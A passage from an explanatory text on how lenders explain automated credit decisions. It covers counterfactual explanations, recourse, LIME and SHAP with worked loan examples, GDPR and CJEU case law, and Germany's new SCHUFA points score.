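The nearest counterfactual is not much use to this applicant because it depends on time passing, which she cannot control. If she expects a promotion, the one about income would help her more. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem and recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, which a program can often find by starting the search from different random points.

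The lender then has to decide which counterfactuals to send the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that this gives the lender considerable power, which it could use in its own interest rather than the applicant's. Even a well-meaning lender has to guess what would suit the applicant, or collect more information about her life to find out.

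They also question whether the spread of the data can make features comparable. Suppose most of the bank's applicants had moved recently, so that the spread of years was 1 instead of 3. The extra 1.5 years would then count as a distance of 1.5, and the search would recommend changing the income instead, although neither the applicant nor the formula had changed. The spread measures how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for any one person to change.

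Longer lists also reveal more of the model. In this example, two answers are enough to reconstruct the whole lending rule, because both lie on the line that separates approvals from refusals, and two points determine a line. Each answer reveals far less of a model with hundreds of features. But Barocas and colleagues expect that long lists, or tools that let customers try out changes, will eventually expose the model. They also expect that firms will not adopt methods that fail to protect it.

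### Changes a person can make

Recourse researchers restrict the search to changes the person can make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing *actionable* inputs, such as income but not age. They criticise the method of Wachter and colleagues because it lacks this restriction and so can recommend changing an attribute that the person cannot change.

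Their search considers only a set A(x) of feasible actions for a person with features x. A(x) allows no change to an *immutable* feature. Some others can change in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The output is a *flipset*, a list of alternative sets of changes that would each reverse the decision. The feasible actions can differ between two people with identical records, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses how to personalise A(x).

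For linear models like the bank's formula, Ustun and colleagues' program can search exhaustively for feasible changes that would reverse a decision, so if it finds none, none exist. Suppose the bank treats years at the address as fixed and assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than €10,000 before reapplying. The applicant needs an increase of €12,000, so she would have no recourse even if the bank published the formula.

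To see how ordinary design choices affect this, they trained a series of models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, using a setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. Increasing it made little difference to accuracy, but the median customer with recourse had to move some feature by 39 percentiles instead of 20, and more customers had no recourse. They traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that records only *recent* defaults, so that an old default eventually stops counting. The lender could find this problem by auditing the model before using it, but an applicant could hardly have discovered it from her own letter.

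### Changes that bring other changes with them

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she needs €12,000 more. She takes a job in another city at €52,000 and moves house, which resets her years at the address to 0. Her new score is 2.6 + 0 − 3 = −0.4, and the bank refuses her again. After moving, she would have needed an income of €60,000 to pass. If she had stayed at her old address for another year and received a €4,000 raise, her score would have been 2.2 + 0.8 − 3 = 0, and she would have passed with a third of the raise the bank had said she needed.

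The counterfactual was correct on the assumption that everything else stayed the same, but it fails as advice because her actions affect several features at once. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, explain this in terms of cause and effect. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The usual method would have him earn $100,000 or save another $5,000. But if people in his position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to his balance, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

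"Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proposes searching for the action that takes the least effort, instead of the altered record closest to the person's own. A causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others, predicts what else an action will change, and the program then checks whether the person would pass after those changes. The paper proves that, in general, a person who changes just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed the new result only if those features do not influence any others. Income, for example, fails this condition because it influences savings.

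The equations are hard to obtain. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models because they thought it would be extremely hard for a company to build an accurate one and explain it to a customer. They also argued that someone checking her file for mistakes does not need one. If a clerk mistypes her income, her address history stays the same, so it makes sense to vary one entry at a time. This is a good argument when the purpose is to contest a decision, but it does not help the applicant who moved to another city.

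### When the model or the population changes

If the applicant follows the first piece of advice and waits eighteen months, the bank may retrain its model in the meantime and lower the weight on years at her address from 0.4 to 0.3. With 2.5 years at her address, she would then score 2 + 0.75 − 3 = −0.25 and be refused, even though she did what the bank suggested.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that the bank could either keep the old model for people who have received advice based on it, or promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Either would make the advice dependable, but the bank would have to lend under a rule that it may now think wrong. They also recommend that companies either compute counterfactuals when they make a decision or archive the model. A company that did neither could not reliably explain a decision to someone like CK, who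 was still in court years after she was refused.

Advice can also demand larger changes from people whose age group was missing from the training data. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same people without the 14,380 who were under 35. They set both models to approve one applicant in ten. To be approved, the median young adult needed to shift a feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. A lender that built its model on older customers and then offered loans to younger ones could cause this unintentionally. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating recourse methods reproducibly, makes it easier to compare methods under the same conditions.

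### What legal experts found missing

These refinements all concern advice. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) instead asked whether people who know the GDPR think such explanations serve the rights it grants. They contacted around thirty legal experts on automated decisions, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour.

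The questionnaire asked each expert to imagine being the in-house legal consultant of a bank that had refused a loan. The bank's model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on 1,000 German loans from the 1970s. Every expert saw an overview of the model's most influential features and two of three explanations of the individual decision. One of the three was a feature attribution. The other two were:

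- DiCE, which shows several altered versions of the customer's record that the model would accept. Six experts assessed it.
- LORE, which gives one if-then rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite decision. Four experts assessed it.

One of the refused customers was unemployed, had no current account and wanted to borrow €1,282. DiCE produced a table of twenty features with two alternatives. In both, the customer had a current account with a balance below zero instead of no account. One alternative also added a guarantor, and the other gave the customer three or more dependants. According to the shorter LORE rule, the model would have accepted the customer if "checking_account" had been above 0.50, with everything else unchanged. That figure was on a rescaled range with no unit, so even a reader who understood the rule could not tell what balance it meant.

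The experts mostly found the explanations incomplete and hard to follow. They wanted plain text alongside the tables and rules. They thought LORE did not make clear how changes other than the one it named would affect the result. Several wanted the reasons behind the decision, and participants in two interviews argued strongly for adding a justification, including how the decision complied with the law. One said that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make.

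DiCE did somewhat better on the right to contest a decision. In a small majority of answers, the experts rated it good enough for a customer to exercise that right, and one noted that it let the customer check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. But they rated it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Another expert thought it would "make a customer happy" by showing her how to improve her chances, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

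The sample is far too small to show what European lawyers think in general. State and colleagues recruited mostly academics through their own network, and they acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. They also told participants to assume that the bank was honest, a generous assumption given CK's experience. The list of missing items is more informative than the ratings, because a better search for counterfactuals would not supply most of them, especially the justification.

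### Can a counterfactual show that a decision was wrong?

Critics object that a counterfactual only shows people how to comply with the bank's rule. Barocas and colleagues compare it with the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they reject, which state the principal reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. These notices are vaguer, with phrases such as "length of employment", but they work more like a justification because they are meant to identify what counted against the applicant. Someone who receives only a counterfactual may get useful advice but never learn that another factor counted more heavily against her.

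Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual helps people contest decisions because it shows them which data to check. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but in their reading it does not require a company to say which records affected the decision, and a company may hold tens of thousands. If a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, she knows to check the income on file.

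The reply is sound, but the nearest counterfactual may not involve the entry that is wrong. Suppose the applicant actually earns €55,000 and the bank has recorded €40,000. With the correct figure she would have scored 2.75 + 0.4 − 3 = 0.15 and passed, so the refusal was wrong. The nearest counterfactual, however, changes her years at the address. Those are recorded correctly, so she finds nothing to dispute and waits eighteen months for a loan she should already have had. To help her contest the decision, the bank would have to list every entry whose correction could have reversed it, however large the change is by the method's distance measure.

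Another difference is that explanations for contesting a decision should include features that people cannot change, while explanations for recourse should leave them out. In the law-school experiment, the counterfactuals for the two Black students included being white. The filter proposed by Ustun and colleagues would rightly remove this from advice, since the students cannot act on it, but it is valuable evidence because it shows that the prediction depended on race. The Finnish loan applicant had grounds for a discrimination complaint only because nobody had removed the features he could not change from his explanation. A bank that wanted to serve both purposes would need to give people two lists, one with these features and one without.

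A counterfactual that includes race is evidence that the decision depended on it, but race may still have affected the decision even if none of the listed counterfactuals include it, since each reveals only some of what the output depended on. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and add that counterfactuals cannot provide the statistics needed to test a model for bias across a population. Dependence on race also does not by itself prove that a decision was unlawful, because the law may allow a justification.

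An applicant whose data are all correct may still object to the rule itself, for example because she thinks it unfair that the bank penalises people who have recently moved. She can learn from the counterfactual that the bank does this, which gives her something to object to. But she cannot learn from it whether time at an address predicts repayment, or whether the bank had a less harmful way to estimate the risk. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where the rationale of a decision matters, and want research on fuller explanations to continue.

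A counterfactual does have one advantage under the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". If the bank has kept the model, a court or an authority can easily expose a false counterfactual by entering the altered data and seeing whether the result changes. But a counterfactual that passes this test can still be incomplete. A judge could confirm that 2.5 years at the address would have been enough without knowing that the bank had considered the applicant's income.

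## Feature attributions: what LIME and SHAP can and cannot show about a credit decision

A counterfactual can leave out most of the inputs the model used. Feature attributions are more complete because they give every input a number. The number's sign shows whether the input pushed the output up or down. A letter based on them might tell an applicant that her short credit history counted most against her, followed by her existing debts.

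LIME and SHAP are the best-known feature attribution methods. Suppose a bank predicts the risk of default from two facts: whether an applicant has a short credit history, and whether she uses most of the credit she already has. Each is true of a third of applicants, independently of the other. The model predicts a risk of 0.60 for people with both problems and 0.15 for everyone else. One applicant in nine has both, so the average prediction is 1/9 × 0.60 + 8/9 × 0.15 = 0.20. The bank refuses anyone above 0.25. The applicant in this example has both problems, so her predicted risk is 0.60 and the bank refuses her. This rule is simple enough to explain without LIME or SHAP, which makes it easy to check their results.

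### LIME: fitting a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be far too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply among records that closely resemble one person's. LIME looks for a readable model that matches the opaque one there:

1. Alter the person's record x at random to produce many similar records z.
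2. Run the opaque model f on each of them.
3. Give each record the weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from x. Close records count most, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Find the linear model g, with at most K features, that makes the weighted error Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible. Here z′ is the record in a form people can read, such as a list of which words a text contains.
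5. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

In general, LIME picks the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L is the error in step 4 and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the limit of K features.

The loan example has only four possible records: the applicant's own, two with one problem removed, and one with both removed. Suppose LIME samples each equally often and D² is the number of changed entries. Both features then get the same coefficient, which is 0.44 if σ is 0.5, 0.33 if σ is 1, and 0.25 if σ is 2. With a small σ, the fit depends almost entirely on the closest records, and removing one problem lowers the risk by 0.45. With a larger σ, the record with both problems removed counts for more. Its risk is also 0.15, so removing the second problem lowers the risk no further, and the fitted line is flatter.

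No choice of σ makes the line fit all four records, because a linear model cannot express a rule in which two problems matter only together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the case. They point out that LIME can measure how well g fits the altered records and report this to the user. With many features, LIME can try only a sample of the possible records, so chance also affects the explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in fitting the explanation itself.

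### SHAP: sharing out the prediction

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for a person and its average prediction.

SHAP first needs to know what each group of features achieves without the rest. In the widely used version that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe, the program fixes the features in a group J at the person's values, fills in the others from a reference set of people, and averages the model's outputs. The result is v(J). For the loan applicant, with all applicants as the reference set:

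| Features fixed at her values | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Short credit history | 1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.30 |
| High credit use | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 |

The SHAP value of feature j is then

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J))

- The sum runs over every group J of features that does not include j, including the empty group.
- d is the number of features, and |J| is the number in the group.
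- The second bracket is the amount that j adds when it joins the group.
- The first bracket is a weight. It makes Φⱼ the average of what j adds over all the orders in which the features could join.

With two features, there are only two orders, and each counts for half. Adding the short credit history first raises the predicted risk from 0.20 to 0.30, a gain of 0.10. Adding it second raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.60, a gain of 0.30. The average gain is 0.20. High credit use also gets 0.20, and together they account for the whole gap of 0.40 between her prediction and the average prediction. With twenty features there are more than a million groups of features, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

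### Why an attribution does not answer "what if?"

The applicant might take the 0.20 to mean that a longer credit history would lower her risk to 0.40. That is still above the bank's limit, so she would see no point in waiting and reapplying.

She would be wrong. If the program averages out her credit history and keeps her credit use fixed, the prediction falls by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30. If she actually acquires a long history, it falls by 0.45, to 0.15, and she gets the loan. The SHAP value is correct, but it measures one feature's share of the 0.40 gap that the two features produced together. The two drops of 0.30 cannot be used as shares because they add up to more than the gap.

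The shares also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with, even if she and the model stay the same. Suppose the bank compares her only with other people who use most of their credit. Their average risk is 0.30, and they all have the same credit use as she does, so that feature gets nothing and her credit history gets the full 0.30. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a letter would have to state which one the bank used for the reader to be able to interpret its numbers.

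Regulators face this difficulty too. In its draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority asks for the weight of each factor in the person's case. In this example, the weight of a short credit history could be 0.20, 0.30 or 0.45, so an authority that wanted comparable explanations would have to specify which weight it meant.

### Methods that disagree about the same decision

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at US technology and finance firms. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They were concerned when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.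 One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement for LIME, a sampling version of SHAP called KernelSHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. One dataset held seven features and a risk score from a system called COMPAS for each of 4,937 US defendants. Another was the set of 1,000 German loans also used in the experiment with legal experts. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but any two sets of five features chosen from seven share at least three. Disagreement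 was generally stronger on the loans, which have twenty features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

In a separate study, 25 academics and industry practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations of the neural network's predictions. They judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. When asked which they would rely on, they gave these main kinds of reason:

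- One method was better in itself, because of its theory or because it was newer (33 per cent).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for data in tables (23 per cent).

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half of those used a personal rule of thumb to resolve them, and another 36 per cent had no way to do so.

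Methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. On the bank's model, LIME with σ = 1 gives each feature 0.33 and SHAP gives each 0.20, and both calculations are right. The answers about intuition are more worrying, because developers want explanations partly to find out whether a model relies on something it should not. Someone who chooses the explanation that looks more sensible may discard the one that would have revealed this.

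*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models for agreement between explanation methods as well as for accuracy, so that developers can control how much the methods conflict. A bank would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Rankings that change when the bank retrains

A single method can also give conflicting explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a credit model that uses both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are usually strongly correlated in lending data. Training involves some randomness, such as in which records the program samples. If a bank trains the same kind of model twenty times on the same data, SHAP can rank income first in about half the models and the debt-to-income ratio first in the rest. Caraker and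 colleagues found unstable rankings of this kind in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

When two features carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves them tied. The proof has been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. For example, one model can rely mainly on income and another on the debt ratio, and both predict equally well. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both.

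Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models and testing whether the gap between two features' importance scores is large relative to its variation across models. If the bank averages the scores across 25 or more models, fewer than 1 per cent of the rankings flip, and equally important features are tied.

An explanation averaged over 25 models would be hard to reconcile with the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", because the bank used only one of those models to refuse the applicant. The bank could avoid this problem by basing its decisions on the average prediction of all 25. An applicant's SHAP values for the averaged model are the averages of her SHAP values for the separate models, so the explanation would then describe the model used to refuse her.

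### Proofs that attributions can be no better than guessing

The loan example might look like an unlucky case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, showed that the problem is general. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP has and LIME in general does not:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the person's prediction minus the average prediction over the reference set.
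- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have received on its own.

A model with one feature shows the problem with completeness. Suppose a bank predicts risk from income alone, an applicant's predicted risk is 0.60, and the average prediction is 0.20. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.40. This attribution is the same whether an extra €1,000 would raise her predicted risk, lower it or leave it unchanged, because the average depends mostly on people whose incomes are very different from hers.

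The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose someone uses an attribution to test whether raising a feature would increase the output. The test's *sensitivity* is the probability that it detects such an increase when there is one, and its *specificity* is the probability that it reports none when there is none, each for the least favourable model. For any test that uses only the attribution, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof works by holding the model's behaviour near the person fixed and changing it elsewhere to produce any desired attribution. Neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not, and attributions describe them correctly.

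Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions work better on real models than in the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which covered credit approvals. For twenty cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict both whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but they failed in many cases, and there was no way to know in advance which would work.

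Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should decide exactly what they want to know and then test it by running the model on altered inputs. They calculate that a user needs about 20,000 runs for a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting whether small changes in any of ten features move the output by more than 1 per cent, even if the output cannot change abruptly. But if an applicant asks what a longer credit history would have done, the bank can find out with one quick run.

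### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether the recipient of an explanation, including a counterfactual, learns anything about the model that the prediction did not already reveal.

As far as the applicant knows, the bank might be using any of several models. Her prediction lets her rule out the models that would have given her a different one, and an explanation lets her also rule out those that would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation *informative* if this tells her something about other cases. More exactly, for a random sample of other records, there must be some chance that the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before.

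By this test, SHAP is uninformative if the bank might be using a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that match the applicant's exactly in at least one entry. A deep enough tree can give any finite sample of other people any predictions and still leave her SHAP values unchanged. If she knows the tree has at most K levels, SHAP becomes informative, because such a tree can produce at most 2ᴷ different outputs, too few to fit every pattern. Gradients likewise become informative if she knows they are limited in size and cannot change too quickly.

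How much a counterfactual reveals depends on how the bank finds it. If it is guaranteed to be the nearest record with a different outcome, it is informative even for complex models, because every closer record must have the same outcome as the applicant's. Most search programs cannot guarantee this, so their counterfactuals show only the outcome for one altered record, not for similar ones. An applicant who earned slightly more than the counterfactual specified could still be refused.

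Collecting more explanations does not help, because the results hold for any finite number of them, even if the bank is honest. But the results assume a strict standard, under which the applicant must be able to rule models out with certainty. People usually draw conclusions that are only probable, and Günther and colleagues leave that case to future research. An applicant may also reasonably assume that her bank's model is not wildly erratic. If the explanation is useful only because of this assumption, someone else ought to check it, since she cannot.

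### When the two sides have opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the value of an explanation depends on who provides it. In what the paper calls a cooperative context, developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial context, because the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to provide the explanation that is hardest to dispute.

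This would matter less if there were one true explanation against which a judge could compare the bank's. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated model there is none. Someone has to choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and many different choices are defensible. Their experiments show how much depends on them:

- Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one prediction about the same person.
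- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions on a diabetes dataset, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- On the German loans, each applicant had more than 100 possible counterfactuals. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

A bank can therefore follow accepted practice at every step and still get the explanation that suits it best. Researchers have also shown that attributions can be deliberately manipulated to mislead.

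Bordt and colleagues argue that having an authority check the explanations does not solve the problem. To find out whether an explanation reflects the model at all, an examiner must at least be able to run the model on inputs she chooses. But she can then test directly whether the model treats women worse than men, for example, and does not need an explanation that the bank selected. They add that if lawmakers want to leave lenders no discretion at all, the only solution is to forbid opaque models for such decisions and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

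The argument is convincing for authorities, and it suits the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, which already brings the material before an authority or court. It is weaker for applicants such as CK, who could not run Dun & Bradstreet's model and needed some account of the decision before she could ask anyone else to investigate it. An authority could also limit the bank's choices by prescribing the method and the reference data in advance. The prescribed method would not be the only correct one, but the bank could no longer pick whichever made its decision look best. The bank would still choose the model, so the authority would need to test that too.

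### Which kind of faithfulness does the law require?

The CJEU left open how to measure faithfulness, and researchers have proposed many ways to do it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses eight of them. Some check whether the attributions predict how the output changes when the inputs change. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the features named in the explanation are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how close the score stays to the original when only those features are kept. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

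They give the example of an applicant with four problems. The model measures risk in log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up. A short credit history and high credit use together raise the score by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Problem | Fall in score if only this one is removed | Increase in score if only this one is present | Shapley share |
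|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| High credit use | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

High credit use is a better explanation than late payments by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 4, while removing late payments lowers it by 3. Late payments are better by sufficiency, because high credit use alone would not have raised the score. The Shapley shares also favour late payments, because they give high credit use only half of the joint effect of 4.

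Official guidance requires the principal reasons in US refusal notices to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley shares. A notice with two reasons would then name late payments and recent inquiries. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her more than fixing either listed problem.

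Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right criterion depends on the explanation's purpose. US notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help people correct errors or improve their applications. The second purpose favours giving the reasons whose correction would make the most difference, and comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, as one method in the official guidance does, instead of with an ideal customer. But they do not conclude that lenders should always rank reasons by the effect of removing them. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two problems is present, and the applicant has both. Removing one problem leaves the penalty in place, so by this measure neither contributed to it.

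European law is worded differently but has a similar purpose: it is meant to let the person contest the decision. As with counterfactuals, she therefore needs to know every entry whose correction could have changed the result. Comprehensiveness measures something close to this. The either-or penalty shows that these entries are not always enough, so she should also be told about any problem that would have led to a refusal by itself.

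The words "procedure and principles actually applied" may require yet another kind of explanation. The most faithful account of the first example's model is the sentence "A short credit history counts against people only if they also use most of their credit." An ordinary attribution cannot convey this rule, whichever criterion it satisfies, because it gives one number for each feature and none for how two features interact.

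### Finding errors, and reporting stability

Developers can still use attributions as leads to follow up. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right about 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. But LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The model had learned a quirk of the collection and would have failed elsewhere. The test score could not reveal this because the test messages had the same quirk.

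A credit model could similarly rely on an application number that happens to correlate with repayment in old files. An attribution that ranked the number highly would alert the developers, who could remove the number and see whether the predictions changed. If the attribution was misleading, they would waste a few hours of work. An applicant can't run this test because she has no access to the model, and a misleading attribution may deprive her of the chance to contest the refusal.

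Stability checks can also make attributions more useful outside the development team. Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations include information about how complex the model is, or how stable it is near the case being explained. A bank could report that its model is a decision tree with at most four levels, or that the order of the top features stayed the same when it retrained the model 25 times. Few applicants could make much use of such statements on their own, but an authority could verify them. A bank that found its rankings were unstable would also know not to include them in letters to applicants.

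## The German credit score that became a points table

A lender can avoid much of the trouble with LIME and SHAP by using a model that people can read for themselves. In March 2026, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, introduced such a model, a score whose points anyone can look up and add. It had refused for years to disclose how it calculated its earlier scores.

SCHUFA is a private company that predicts whether people will pay what they owe. According to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), the company holds data on about 68 million people in Germany, and around 11,000 companies can query that data. A poor score can prevent someone from getting a loan, a flat, a phone contract or the option to pay an online shop by invoice.

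### A secret formula, and a score that nobody used

Before the change there was no single SCHUFA score. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a report on the company's plans from 2024, puts the number at well over fifty. Six were for whole industries, such as banks or mail-order firms, and others were for particular transactions or individual business customers. Together they drew on about 250 criteria, according to Logan, in *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*

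People who asked for their own data received a "basic score", a weighted average of SCHUFA's other scores. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, told journalists that the basic score "does not actually play a role" in decisions. Even someone who understood their basic score would therefore not have understood the score that a bank saw.

The scores were opaque mainly because SCHUFA kept them secret. It calculated them with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that specialists can interpret. But the scores were also complicated. Applying for one credit card could affect six factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest one and the number of current accounts, and these factors interacted.

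German courts let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled on a claim by a woman whose car loan had at first fallen through because SCHUFA had supplied wrong information about her. The court held that, under the data protection act of the time, SCHUFA had to tell her which of her data had gone into the score but could withhold the formula, including the weights and the groups it had compared her with.

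### When producing a score counts as a decision

The GDPR replaced those rules in 2018. That year a woman known in court papers as OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information, and that its business customers made the decisions. The authority declined to intervene, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred her case to the EU Court of Justice.

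In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the CJEU read "decision" in Article 22(1) of the GDPR broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's processing was automated profiling. To decide whether a score affects people significantly enough, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

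A narrower reading would have left OQ without an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. Under the Court's reading, SCHUFA must give her information about the logic involved. The CJEU defined what that information must include in CK's case in 2025. Scoring of this kind also needs one of the permissions in Article 22(2). The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law gave one, because the relevant section regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies create them.

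*Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025), published by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes a practical weakness in the ruling. SCHUFA's duties depend on how heavily a lender relies on the score, and an applicant cannot see that. The regional court in Bamberg found decisive reliance in one consumer's case, but the next consumer may have to sue to establish the same thing. The vzbv wants the law to presume decisive reliance unless the company using the score, which has the evidence, shows otherwise.

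German courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA must explain. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside earlier judgments on the question and sent four cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

### One tenant's score

The new score runs from 100 to 999 and uses twelve criteria. Jäger lists the minimum and maximum points for each, and SCHUFA publishes the steps in between on its website. Suppose a tenant has never missed a payment, has had a current account with an overdraft for ten years, and has no loans or credit card. Three months ago she moved for work. In the past year she has opened a second account, and two shops have checked her credit.

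| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | Three months | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | One | 82 |
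| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | No instalment loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee for one | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **700** |

On the scale given by the expatriate website Expatica, the tenant's 700 points are "acceptable", and "good" starts at 709. She can see immediately how moving affected her score, because SCHUFA awards no points for the first seven months at an address and 63 after ten years. If she had lived in her old flat for ten years and stayed there, she would have 763 points and a "good" score.

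She can also find out how applying for her first credit card would affect her score. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a card and none to people whose first card is less than six months old. The application would also count as a second inquiry unless it came within 28 days of the first, and SCHUFA gives 82 points for one inquiry but 44 for two. Her score would fall by 24 + 38 = 62 points to 638, just below "acceptable".

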